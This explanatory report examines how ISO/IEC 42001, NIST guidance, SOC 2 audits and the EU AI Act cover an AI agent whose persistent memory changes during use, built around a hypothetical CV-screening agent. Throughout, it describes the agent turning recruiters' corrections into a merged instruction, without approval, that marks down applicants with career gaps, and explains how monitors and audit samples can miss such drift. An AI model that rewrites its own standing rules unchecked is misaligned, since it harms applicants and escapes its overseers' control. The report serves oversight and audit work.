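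Control A.7.4 requires data used to operate an AI system to meet the organisation's own quality requirements, and the guidance includes considering the effect of bias. The guidance on technical documentation, under control A.6.2.7, mentions changes made during operation and a plan for rolling the system back after a failure. For the CV agent, a rollback plan would have to include the memory, because reinstalling an earlier version of the software would leave the career-gap instruction in place.

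However, Annex B has less force than Annex A. An organisation must justify leaving out an Annex A control, but it need not explain why it ignored Annex B guidance. An auditor can therefore object if the employer has no logs without a good reason, but has much weaker grounds for insisting that the logs include memory writes.

### What could an auditor demand?

Defenders of the standard can reasonably reply that ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to apply to any organisation and any AI system, so it leaves the details to each organisation's risk assessment. Clause 6.1.3 requires organisations to identify any controls they need beyond those in Annex A. The employer is free to bring the agent's memory fully into its management system.

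Suppose the employer records the risk that its agent will learn unfair rules from recruiters. It decides to log the source of every memory write, run the paired-CV test each month on the live agent, and treat any new standing instruction about ranking as a significant change. Clause 8.1 then requires the employer to carry out these controls and monitor whether they work.

The auditor could then demand the monthly test results and records of where a few of the stored instructions came from. The career-gap instruction would require a new risk assessment, so the auditor could also ask for that and for evidence that someone acted on it. If the employer had skipped two months of tests, the auditor could record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. Clause 10.2 would then require the employer to find the cause and check for similar failures elsewhere.

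This is far more useful than an audit of 300 change tickets, but it works only because the employer was candid about the risk. If the employer leaves memory out of its risk assessment, the auditor has to argue that the employer's process for identifying risks is inadequate. A well-trained auditor could do that, since ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to know about bias and risk assessment in AI, but another might accept the employer's view that stored corrections are ordinary data.

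The auditor also can't tell the employer how to fix the problem. To stay independent, certifiers may not consult for their clients on AI management or recommend specific solutions. An auditor may point out that the employer has no way to detect behavioural drift, but may not suggest using paired CVs to detect it.

ISO/IEC 42001 also sets no limit on how many places an applicant may lose because of a career gap. The employer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to legal requirements. An auditor can check that the employer ran the test, compared the result with its criteria and responded.

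### Whose certificate is it?

A buyer will usually see the supplier's certificate, and can mistakenly think it covers what the agent stored after deployment. The supplier's management system may cover how it designs, tests and updates the screening agent, but the 40,000 memory writes happened at the employer, as the agent worked with the employer's recruiters and applicants. Unless the supplier monitors its customers' memory stores, its auditor has no reason to look at them.

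Controls A.10.2 to A.10.4 deal with suppliers and customers. An organisation that adopts them must allocate responsibilities among the parties, check that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI, and consider its customers' needs. Under the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, a supplier should tell customers the limits of the domain in which its system is valid. For an agent with persistent memory, one such limit might be that the supplier tested it only with an empty store.

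The clean-up routine shows why the allocation of responsibilities has to be specific. The supplier wrote the routine, so its auditor could examine whether the design preserves the conditions attached to a correction. But only the employer can judge whether the merged instruction is acceptable for its vacancies, because its own recruiters wrote the corrections. If the contract just makes the customer "responsible for its data", there may be nobody checking what the routine does to that data. The employer should ask for the supplier's written allocation and check that it explicitly mentions memory.

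### The European quality-management standard

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) as a European standard on 13 March 2026. National standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it. Because CEN did not change the text, European adoption did not clarify how the standard applies to memory.

A different standard, EN 18286, which many discussions still call by its draft name, prEN 18286, is more closely connected to the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), announced its publication in July and called it the first harmonised standard for the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Because of that citation, a provider that follows the standard is presumed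 to meet the legal requirements it covers, mainly those of Article 17, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

The October 2025 draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) differs from ISO/IEC 42001 in what it manages. Under the draft, the provider must identify the AI systems that its quality system covers, and "quality" means compliance with the AI Act. The draft also has a clause on changes to AI systems, which is separate from its clause on planning changes and appears alongside clauses on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. An auditor using such a standard has to start from identified products and ask how the provider handles changes to them.

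The draft also repeats the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which depends partly on whether the provider foresaw or planned the change in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that changes in systems that keep learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and assessed them in advance. A supplier of a CV-screening agent therefore has a reason to set out beforehand what its agent may learn. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation decide whether a change is "significant", and no comparable legal status depends on that decision.

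Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is a standard for an organisation's procedures, and separate standards are to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. CEN-CENELEC's claim that EN 18286 "changes everything" is therefore too strong. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so suppliers are under less immediate pressure to comply.

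EN 18286 is written for providers, and the hypothetical employer is a deployer. Its supplier could have an excellent procedure for monitoring products after sale and still miss the career-gap instruction if it receives no information from the employer's copy. The employer would be wise to agree with the supplier on what information to send back, such as the results of its paired-CV tests. It could share those results without handing over the memory store or any real applicant's CV.

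## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask for?

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks organisations to monitor their AI systems after deployment, manage changes to them and be ready to switch them off. An employer that did all of this thoroughly would have a good chance of finding the notes about career gaps. But the framework doesn't say how often to check, how much change is too much or what the records should contain, and it doesn't require an outside assessor. NIST has also started several projects on agents, but the main ones haven't yet produced guidance on managing persistent memory.

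### The four functions

Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and accountability for AI. Map covers identifying what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers deciding which risks to treat and what to do when something goes wrong. NIST designed Govern to run through the other three functions and wants risk management to be "continuous" throughout a system's life.

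NIST divides each function into subcategories. Most are one sentence long, and they describe an outcome but not how to achieve it. The table lists the subcategories that matter most for an agent that changes during use.

| Subcategory | Outcome | What the employer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | The organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems | List the CV agent together with its memory store |
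| Measure 2.4 | It monitors how each system and its components behave in production | Run the paired CVs on the live agent |
| Measure 3.1 | It regularly identifies and tracks risks, including unanticipated and emergent ones | Search the memory for new rules about ranking |
| Manage 2.4 | It can override or deactivate a system whose results don't fit its intended use, and someone is responsible for doing so | Name a person who can take the agent offline or turn off its memory |
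| Manage 4.1 | It carries out a monitoring plan after deployment, including incident response and change management | Decide which memory writes need approval, and from whom |

Some of these outcomes suit persistent memory better than the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 do. Measure 3.1 applies to risks that nobody anticipated, so it covers the career-gap instruction even though nobody proposed it. Measure 2.4 covers the memory store as long as the employer listed it as a component when mapping the system.

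Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* reprints Manage 4.1, which calls for ways of "capturing and evaluating input from users". The CV agent already captures recruiters' corrections, and an employer could present this as evidence that it follows the framework, even though those corrections taught the agent to mark down carers. Manage 4.1 also calls for a way to appeal, but an applicant ranked thirty-first does not know about the instruction to mark down carers.

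### What NIST leaves to the organisation

Govern 1.5 calls for ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process, but leaves "determining the frequency of periodic review" to the organisation. That wording appears in a crosswalk in which NIST matches its framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The crosswalk pairs Govern 1.5 with the ISO clauses on risk and impact assessments, which also let the organisation choose the intervals, so neither gives buyers a specific figure.

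NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* lists some of them, such as watching for suppliers with "incomplete software change management" and keeping risk documents in a secure, organised repository. Both are sensible, but an employer could follow them without recording any memory writes. NIST's *Manage*, the part of the Playbook on the fourth function, states that NIST will update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework.

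Suppose one employer runs the paired-CV test every Monday and investigates whenever applicants with gaps lose more than two places on average. Another runs the test once a year and has no rule for acting on the result. Both can say they monitor the agent in production. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who didn't develop the system, so the employer can use its own staff.

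A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's statement that it follows the framework until the supplier specifies what the framework leaves open. The buyer should ask how often the supplier tests the agent, what result would make the supplier act, who runs the test and whether the agent's memory is in place during the test.

### Is the flexibility justified?

Voluntary guidance for every sector has to stay general, because a limit on lost ranking places would mean nothing to a hospital or a power company. Any threshold for behavioural drift that NIST had set in 2023 would also have been largely a guess. In a March report on monitoring AI after deployment, NIST (2026) describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as still at an early stage.

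Industry groups want guidance on agents to stay flexible too. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the comments NIST received on agent security, more than 80 of them substantive. Nine trade associations and advocacy groups, including BSA and TechNet, urged NIST to keep its guidance voluntary. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that rules written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers. This concern is reasonable because a small supplier may not be able to afford the constant monitoring that a large one can.

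But voluntary guidance often becomes a de facto requirement later. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, insurers to use it in underwriting, and the US government to add it to its purchasing rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) likewise notes that nonbinding NIST frameworks often influence procurement standards and regulators' expectations. If this happens with a text that sets no minimum, the employer could defend itself by pointing to its monitoring plan, even if the plan was too weak to find anything.

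The case for flexibility is much stronger for thresholds than for records. How many places an applicant may reasonably lose depends on the job and the law, but a recruiter, a hospital and a bank could all record when an agent stored information and where that information came from. Wallsten and Oh Lam object that a standard can favour firms whose products already match it. NIST could reduce that risk here by specifying what a record must contain and letting suppliers choose the software.

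Testing on fixed dates suits an agent that changes slowly, but the simulated customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment went from stable to unsafe within ten rounds. NIST could ask organisations to schedule tests by the number of memory writes as well as by date, without setting the same number for everyone.

### The initiative and the request for information

On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands: supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open-source protocols and funding research into the security and identity of agents. On the programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises "voluntary guidelines". Neither text mentions persistent memory, configuration baselines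 or self-modification. The initiative is a plan for producing standards, so it does not yet contain requirements that a supplier could claim to meet.

CAISI had already asked the public in January for information about agent security. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) limits the inquiry to agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". The CV agent would qualify if it could send rejection emails, for example. But a memory write is a persistent change inside the agent, and none of the questions is directly about memory writes.

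Some of the questions come close to addressing persistent memory. One covers how to patch or update agents throughout their life, and another covers "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for unwanted actions. Cancelling a rejection email would be a rollback, but it would leave the instruction that caused the rejection in the agent's memory. Where the phrase "memory management" appears in the request, it refers to how ordinary software handles a computer's memory.

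Many respondents brought up what the request had left out. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, persistent memory was one of the reasons respondents usually gave for distinguishing agents from chatbots and traditional software. The software company Elastic proposed recording a baseline of each agent's behaviour, isolating agents that depart from it and rolling them back before the damage spreads. Other respondents, including the Partnership on AI, warned that logging standards are underdeveloped.

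In May, NIST published the newest official text from this inquiry, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that basic cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting for agents. They also wanted implementation guidance from the government. The report summarises opinions, so an auditor can't use it as a set of requirements.

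### Knowing which agent acted

In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues propose a project on how organisations can identify agents and control what they are allowed to do. Usefully for auditors, they ask how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way, and propose tracking the provenance of users' prompts and of the data an agent receives.

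The same techniques could help the employer trace a stored correction back to a recruiter. But Booth and colleagues don't discuss persistent memory, configuration baselines or self-modification. An agent's identity stays the same when its memory changes, so the CV agent could have the same name and credentials in June as in January but rank the same applicant twenty places lower. A log that records only which agent acted wouldn't show that change.

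The project had not produced its planned practice guide by August. That month, NIST's post *Back to the Future* reviewed common mistakes, such as letting agents use their owners' passwords. It also warned of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. An employer with about 220 memory writes a day could expect the same result if it asked recruiters to approve each one. The project's newest text is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which continued the series on 27 October.

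### The security controls that could cover memory

NIST is preparing overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, to particular kinds of system. These overlays are the work most likely to give auditors something specific to check. NIST proposed five in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. Its draft descriptions list the ability to "adapt" among the characteristics of agents.

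The project changed its name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Buyers will now find it under NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The only draft overlay on that page is for predictive AI, an annotated outline from January. The two overlays for agents are still proposals. The page mentions "configuration settings" among the components that overlays may cover, but not persistent memory or self-modification.

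Digital Health Insights gives CV screening as an example of predictive AI, so the outline may be relevant to the employer. But it deals with using and fine-tuning predictive models, and the CV agent changed without any fine-tuning.

The employer can use NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) without waiting for an overlay. Its controls for configuration management (CM) and for audit and accountability (AU) could cover memory.

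| Control | What it requires | How it could apply to the CV agent |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Document the system's current configuration and keep it up to date | Include a dated copy of the memory store |
| CM-3, configuration change control | Decide which types of change to control, then review, approve and record them | Control new standing instructions about ranking |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Analyse the security and privacy effects of a change before making it | Test a merged instruction before the agent uses it |
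| AU-2, event logging | Choose which events to log | Log memory writes and the retrieval of stored notes |
| AU-3, content of audit records | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who or what was involved | Show whose corrections led to an instruction |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | Keep the logs where the agent can't edit them |

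AU-3 could apply to memory writes almost unchanged, because the details it requires would describe them well. CM-2 needs more care, because a baseline configuration describes how a system is set up, while the baseline in a paired-CV test describes how the agent behaves. The employer needs both, since a copy of the memory store alone won't show that the agent now ranks carers lower.

An employer can leave stored corrections out of change control (CM-3) and the logs (AU-2) by classing them as ordinary data, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001. An overlay could prevent this by stating that an agent's persistent memory is part of its configuration. It could also set values that the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to review the baseline.

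Even a good overlay would have limits, because the project aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The recruiter who wrote "two years out of work, no explanation" had permission to correct the ranking, and no information leaked. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft similarly said in their comments to NIST that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

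NIST has begun to look at that problem. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks. The future work it lists includes updating NIST's incident response guidelines, collecting evidence, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December. The draft may help the employer protect its agent from malicious CVs, but probably not from its own recruiters, who aren't attackers.

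### A framework written for agents

NIST can also adapt the AI Risk Management Framework through profiles, which apply it to a particular sector or technology. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a new profile in April, but that profile is for critical infrastructure.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) calls for a risk management framework for agentic AI, with governance throughout an agent's life and continuous monitoring to assess and contain risks. The agenda came from interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society, followed by a workshop. The participants ranked such a framework tenth in importance among the priorities for AI security and fourth in cost-effectiveness.

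Some authors could profit from the idea. One co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring agents, and three work for Irregular, which sells security assessments. They disclose these interests, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check whether the interests had influenced the recommendations. The rankings are still the opinions of a small group concerned with security, and they don't show that a new framework would prevent harm.

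Most respondents to NIST's request preferred to extend the existing frameworks, and that is probably better for the employer. A profile could keep outcomes such as Measure 2.4 and add that monitoring must include the agent's memory, and the overlays could specify the records. A separate framework would take longer to write and might repeat the same general outcomes.

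## What can a SOC 2 report show about an agent's memory?

A SOC 2 report can show that a supplier controlled who could write to an agent's memory, and screened and recorded every write. It shows this only if the supplier set up those controls and an accountant tested them.

### The description, the controls and the opinion

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for SOC 2 reports. The supplier chooses its own controls, and an accountant judges them against the criteria.

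AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) distinguishes two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers how well those controls worked over a period. A Type 1 report dated the day the invented employer bought its CV-screening agent would cover an empty memory store.

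A Type 2 report is more useful, but it also goes out of date. If the period it covers ended in June and a buyer reads it in December, the agent has since made about 40,000 more memory writes. Suppliers often cover those months with a letter from management stating that nothing important has changed, but the accountant has not examined that claim. A SOC 3 report, the version for general readers, leaves out the detailed tests, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the accountant looked at memory.

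Many of the criteria require controls that "meet the entity's objectives". In SOC 2, those objectives come largely from what the supplier has promised customers in contracts and public statements. If a supplier promises only to keep data secure, the accountant has little reason to look at rankings, but the accountant can test a promise that customers can trace every stored instruction to its source. AICPA says accountants generally don't use these criteria to report on compliance with laws, so a clean opinion doesn't mean that the agent treats applicants lawfully.

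The supplier also chooses which of the five categories the report covers. ANS (2025), an IT services company, has a Type 2 report on security alone, and ATPI (2025) has one on security and availability for its travel-booking system. Even a flawless report with either scope might not show whether a screening agent ranks people correctly.

What a SOC 2 report covers also depends on where the memory is stored. If the supplier hosts the agent and its memory, both can be part of the system that the supplier's management describes. If the memory files stay with the customer, as they do with Anthropic's memory tool, the supplier's accountant will probably never examine them. The rest of this section assumes that the supplier hosts both.

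### What accountants look at

In 2022, the AICPA revised its "points of focus", which are suggestions for applying each criterion, but it didn't change the criteria themselves, as Colby (2023) explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. Accountants don't have to assess every point of focus.

| Criteria | What the supplier must do | Usual evidence | What it could reveal about the CV agent |
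|---|---|---|---|
| CC3.4, risk from change | Assess changes that could significantly affect its internal controls | Risk registers, minutes of risk reviews | Whether anyone considered that the agent can write its own instructions |
| CC6, access | Limit access to authorised people and programs | User lists, role settings, records of staff joining and leaving | Who could write to memory, but not whether they taught it something unfair |
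| CC7, monitoring and incidents | Detect harmful configuration changes and anomalies, and respond to security incidents | Alert settings, samples of alerts, incident reports | Break-ins and faults, but probably not a recruiter's ordinary correction |
| CC8.1, change management | Authorise, test, approve and document changes | A sample of change tickets with approvals and test results | Nothing about memory, unless memory writes count as changes |
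| Processing integrity | Process data completely, accurately and as authorised | Specifications, error logs, comparisons of inputs with outputs | Unfair rankings, if the specification rules them out |
| Confidentiality | Identify, protect and dispose of confidential information | Retention rules, deletion records | Whether the supplier keeps recruiters' remarks too long |
| Privacy | Handle personal information properly from collection to disposal | Privacy notices, samples of access and deletion requests | Whether applicants can see and correct notes about themselves |

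Stored corrections are harder to class as ordinary data under CC8.1 than under ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's catalogue, because CC8.1 covers changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures". Read literally, it applies to every memory write. In practice, nobody raises a ticket when a customer updates an address, and an accountant will usually accept a distinction between changing a system and using it. The supplier defines that distinction when it designs its controls. If it counts only its own engineers' changes as system changes, it will miss the career-gap instruction, even though that instruction affects every later ranking.

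An accountant could also use the 2022 points of focus to examine an agent's memory. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses that nobody should be able to approve or test their own changes. The CV agent's clean-up routine writes a merged instruction and puts it into use without anyone else's approval. The accountant could reasonably object, provided the supplier accepts that the instruction is a change.

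Processing integrity comes closest to the employer's concern. It covers whether a system does its intended job without error or "unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation", which fairly describes what the recruiters did to the agent. However, the accountant judges the results against the supplier's specification. If the specification is to follow recruiters' preferences, ranking a carer thirty-first may count as accurate. If the specification limits the drop for an eighteen-month gap alone to two places, the accountant can ask for the results of the paired-CV test. Processing integrity also has points of focus on keeping records of inputs, processing and storage, so a buyer who cares about memory should ask for a report that includes this category.

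The privacy criteria could miss the problem even if the supplier follows them well. Suppose the applicant whom a recruiter described as "two years out of work, no explanation" asks for the note to be deleted. The supplier deletes it and keeps proof for the accountant. But the general instruction the agent derived from the note contains no personal information, so it stays in memory and keeps affecting other applicants.

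### Finding twenty writes among 40,000

Accountants usually test a sample when a person carries out a control many times. Suppose N memory writes include K harmful ones, and the accountant draws n of them at random. The chance of drawing at least one harmful write is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. For a sample of 25, a common size for a control that operates often, the example gives

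P ≈ 1 − (1 − 25/40,000)^20 ≈ 1.2%

Rearranging the formula gives the sample needed for a 95% chance:

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) = 40,000 × (1 − 0.861) ≈ 5,600

A sample of 25 is good at finding controls that fail often. If 10% of change tickets lacked an approval, the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. But the harmful writes make up only 0.05% of the total. If the accountant found nothing wrong in 25 writes, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of all writes, or some 4,500, were harmful.

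The accountant is even less likely to find a harmful write when sampling across all the supplier's customers. With 50 customers of the same size, there would be two million writes. If all the harmful ones were in this employer's memory, a sample of 25 would have about one chance in 4,000 of including any.

If only the 300 tickets count as changes, then K is zero and so is the chance of finding a harmful write. The accountant can best notice this before sampling, when checking that the list of changes is complete. A list from the software deployment tool will match the tickets, but a list from the memory log will show 40,000 changes without tickets. In a Type 2 report, a buyer can check the description of the tests to see which list the accountant sampled from.

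A targeted sample would be much more likely to include a harmful write. Suppose the twenty harmful writes are among 400 that concern how to rank applicants. A sample of 25 from those 400 has about a 73% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 55 has about a 95% chance. The accountant would still have to recognise the problem on reading it, but reviewing that many writes is realistic.

AICPA's quality rules give accountants a reason to make that effort. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 warning about firms that use the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests in every SOC 2 engagement. An engagement that isn't designed around the client's risks fails to meet professional standards. Peer reviewers who suspect this problem will often compare about five of the firm's engagements. An accountant who samples 25 tickets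 from every client, including one whose agent rewrites its own instructions, would have trouble defending that choice.

### Testing the check instead of the writes

Accountants can address the sampling problem by testing an automated control that screens every write. They can inspect its settings, give it writes it should accept and writes it should reject, and confirm that nobody changed it without approval during the period. Ordinary software gives the same result for the same input, so a few tests can support a conclusion about all 40,000 writes. This works well for a rule such as "reject any write without a named source".

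A small test works less well if the control is a language model that judges whether a note is unfair, because the model can give different verdicts on the same note. The accountant would need a large set of test notes with known answers. If the control rejected all 300 harmful notes in the set, the accountant could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1% of notes like those, but recruiters may write subtler notes that it misses more often.

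The control must also screen every change to memory, including merged, edited and imported entries. A recruiter's correction about one applicant may be acceptable, but the serious harm begins when the clean-up routine merges several corrections into a general instruction. A control that screens only what recruiters type could approve every correction and never check the merged instruction. Deletions need screening too, because removing an exception can turn a narrow rule into a broad one.

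The supplier needs to define in writing what the control should reject, because otherwise the accountant can confirm only that the control ran. The supplier should also record every override of the control and stop the agent from using a note until the control has checked it.

A buyer would learn much more from an opinion on a control like this than from a sample of 25 writes, but the opinion still wouldn't guarantee a memory free of harmful entries. The screening method in *When Should Agents Remember?*, for example, had a harmful-update rate of at least 2.5%, so a control can work as designed and still let the career-gap instruction through. A buyer should ask for the control's measured error rate along with the accountant's opinion.

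### What the supplier's report leaves out

A subservice organisation is another company whose controls the supplier relies on to keep its promises to customers. For the CV agent, this could be the company that provides the underlying model or the cloud company that stores the memory. Management can use the "carve-out" method, which means describing the controls it expects the other company to run without having the accountant test them. The alternative is the "inclusive" method, in which the accountant tests those controls, but the other company has to cooperate and provide its own written assertion. A large model supplier has little reason to do this for one of its many customers, so buyers should expect a carve-out.

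A clean report on the agent may contain no tests of how the model supplier manages its updates. Criterion CC9.2 still requires the agent's supplier to assess and manage the risks from its vendors, so the accountant could ask whether it reads the model supplier's SOC 2 report and tests each new model with the existing memories before switching. A buyer should also ask for the model supplier's report and check that it covers the same months as the agent's report and the service that the agent uses.

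SOC 2 reports also list complementary user entity controls, which the supplier assumes its customers will run. These often include removing former employees' accounts. For an agent that learns, the list might include "the customer reviews preferences learned from its users". The accountant doesn't check whether customers do this, so the supplier can add that line to make the employer responsible for catching the career-gap instruction and still receive a clean opinion.

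A supplier can fairly expect the employer to do this, but that is possible only if the product lets the employer see what the agent has learned, trace it to the original corrections and delete it. The employer should test these functions before signing and assign each control on the list to a named person. The contract will determine whether the employer can also send in its own auditor.

### AICPA's plans for AI

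In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, business professor Robert Seamans gives the example of a company that wants assurance that its résumé-screening software isn't biased against protected groups. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects accountants to examine an AI system's functioning mainly at the company that develops it, and to focus on governance at the companies that use it. That division suits software that works the same way everywhere. But a résumé screener with persistent memory would change as the employer used it, and accountants would be least likely to test how it functions there.

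AICPA is now revising the criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the October draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, data poisoning, training data and automated decisions, among other topics. Of these, automated decisions fit the career-gap problem best, because the recruiters weren't deliberately poisoning the data and their corrections never became training data for the model. If AICPA keeps its current rule, accountants won't have to assess every new point of focus.

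AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. If a supplier waits until then and has its accountant examine a full year, buyers may not see the report until 2029. Suppliers may adopt the criteria early. They can also already use the guidance on generative AI published in February 2026 by COSO, whose control framework underlies the SOC 2 criteria. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the guidance covers autonomous task execution.

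A separate proposal may be more useful for agents with memory. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reports that AICPA also wants to update the criteria for management's description of its system. The new criteria could require management to state whether the system has persistent memory, who or what can write to it, and whether the supplier treats those writes as changes. This would cost suppliers little, and buyers would know straight away if the accountant had tested only tickets.

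AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have also begun offering assurance specifically for AI systems and agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that it combines SOC 2 with a standard called AIUC-1. Here too, a buyer should ask whether the testers used an empty memory store.

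## What must an organisation using an agent do under the EU AI Act?

From 2 December 2027, an employer that uses an agent to screen CVs will have to follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of the agent, monitor it, and stop using it if it threatens applicants' rights. None of these duties mentions memory. Several can cover it, but how far depends heavily on what the supplier puts in the instructions. An organisation whose agent isn't high-risk has far fewer duties, even if the agent learns just as much from its users.

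### Which agents are high-risk?

Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Being an agent or having persistent memory does not make a system high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 4 includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers the invented employer's CV-screening agent. An agent that only arranges interview times could use the same model and memory software without being high-risk.

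The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a tool for ranking applicants among their examples of high-risk systems. Recruiters can overrule the tool, but the Commission still classifies it as high-risk because its rankings are a "primary input" to their decisions. The Commission's online examples also include a background-check tool that flags "unexplained employment gaps". The CV agent had no such function at purchase but later acquired one from its recruiters.

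Article 6(3) exempts some systems in these areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A tool that organises CVs into a searchable database can qualify, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's likely performance or reliability, which the CV agent does. The draft guidelines treat an agent's linked components as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A supplier therefore couldn't get the memory exempted by selling it separately from the ranking tool and arguing that it only stores notes.

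An exemption may no longer apply if an agent's memory changes what the agent does. Suppose the CV database learns which applicants recruiters open first and starts listing similar ones at the top. It now ranks people, although the provider exempted it before sale as a tool for sorting files. The employer will probably notice this before the provider does, and should check whether Article 25 has made the employer responsible for the provider's duties.

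An employer might instead use a general office assistant to screen CVs. Under the draft guidelines, an assistant that its provider markets for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant screening applicants. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that such products are high-risk and warns that it may set a demanding standard for providers. The presumption would help the employer, because the provider of a high-risk system must supply detailed instructions for use.

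The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission scheduled the final version for the end of the year, so an employer should look for that version before relying on these examples.

### Instructions and oversight

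Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. The 2026 amendments left them unchanged, as a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act shows (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

The employer must use the agent according to the provider's instructions. Article 13 requires those instructions to cover the agent's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, necessary maintenance, and any changes that the provider described and assessed in advance. For an agent that learns, the provider should explain in the instructions what the agent may store, which kinds of correction to avoid, and how often to review its memory.

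If the instructions simply tell recruiters to correct any ranking they disagree with, the recruiter who typed "two years out of work, no explanation" followed them. The employer would be complying with this duty while teaching its agent to mark down carers. But Article 26(3) leaves the employer's other legal obligations in place. If most applicants who took time out of work to care for someone are women, for example, the employer could face a claim of indirect sex discrimination.

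The employer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, the provider must design the agent so that these people can spot anomalies, overrule its output and stop it. Recruiters, the obvious choice, may see nothing odd in a ranking that reflects their own views, since they wrote the corrections behind it. They also never see the carers whom the agent ranks below thirtieth.

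The Act does not require the overseer to be independent of the recruiters or to have access to the memory store. The employer would still do better to appoint someone who didn't write the corrections, and to let that person read and delete what the agent has stored. Stopping the agent doesn't delete the note about career gaps, so the agent will retrieve it again after a restart.

### Are stored corrections input data?

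Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or directly acquires and uses to produce an output. CVs qualify, and the recruiters' corrections seem to as well, because the recruiters gave them to the agent and it uses them to rank later applicants. The merged instruction is a harder case because the agent's own clean-up routine wrote it.

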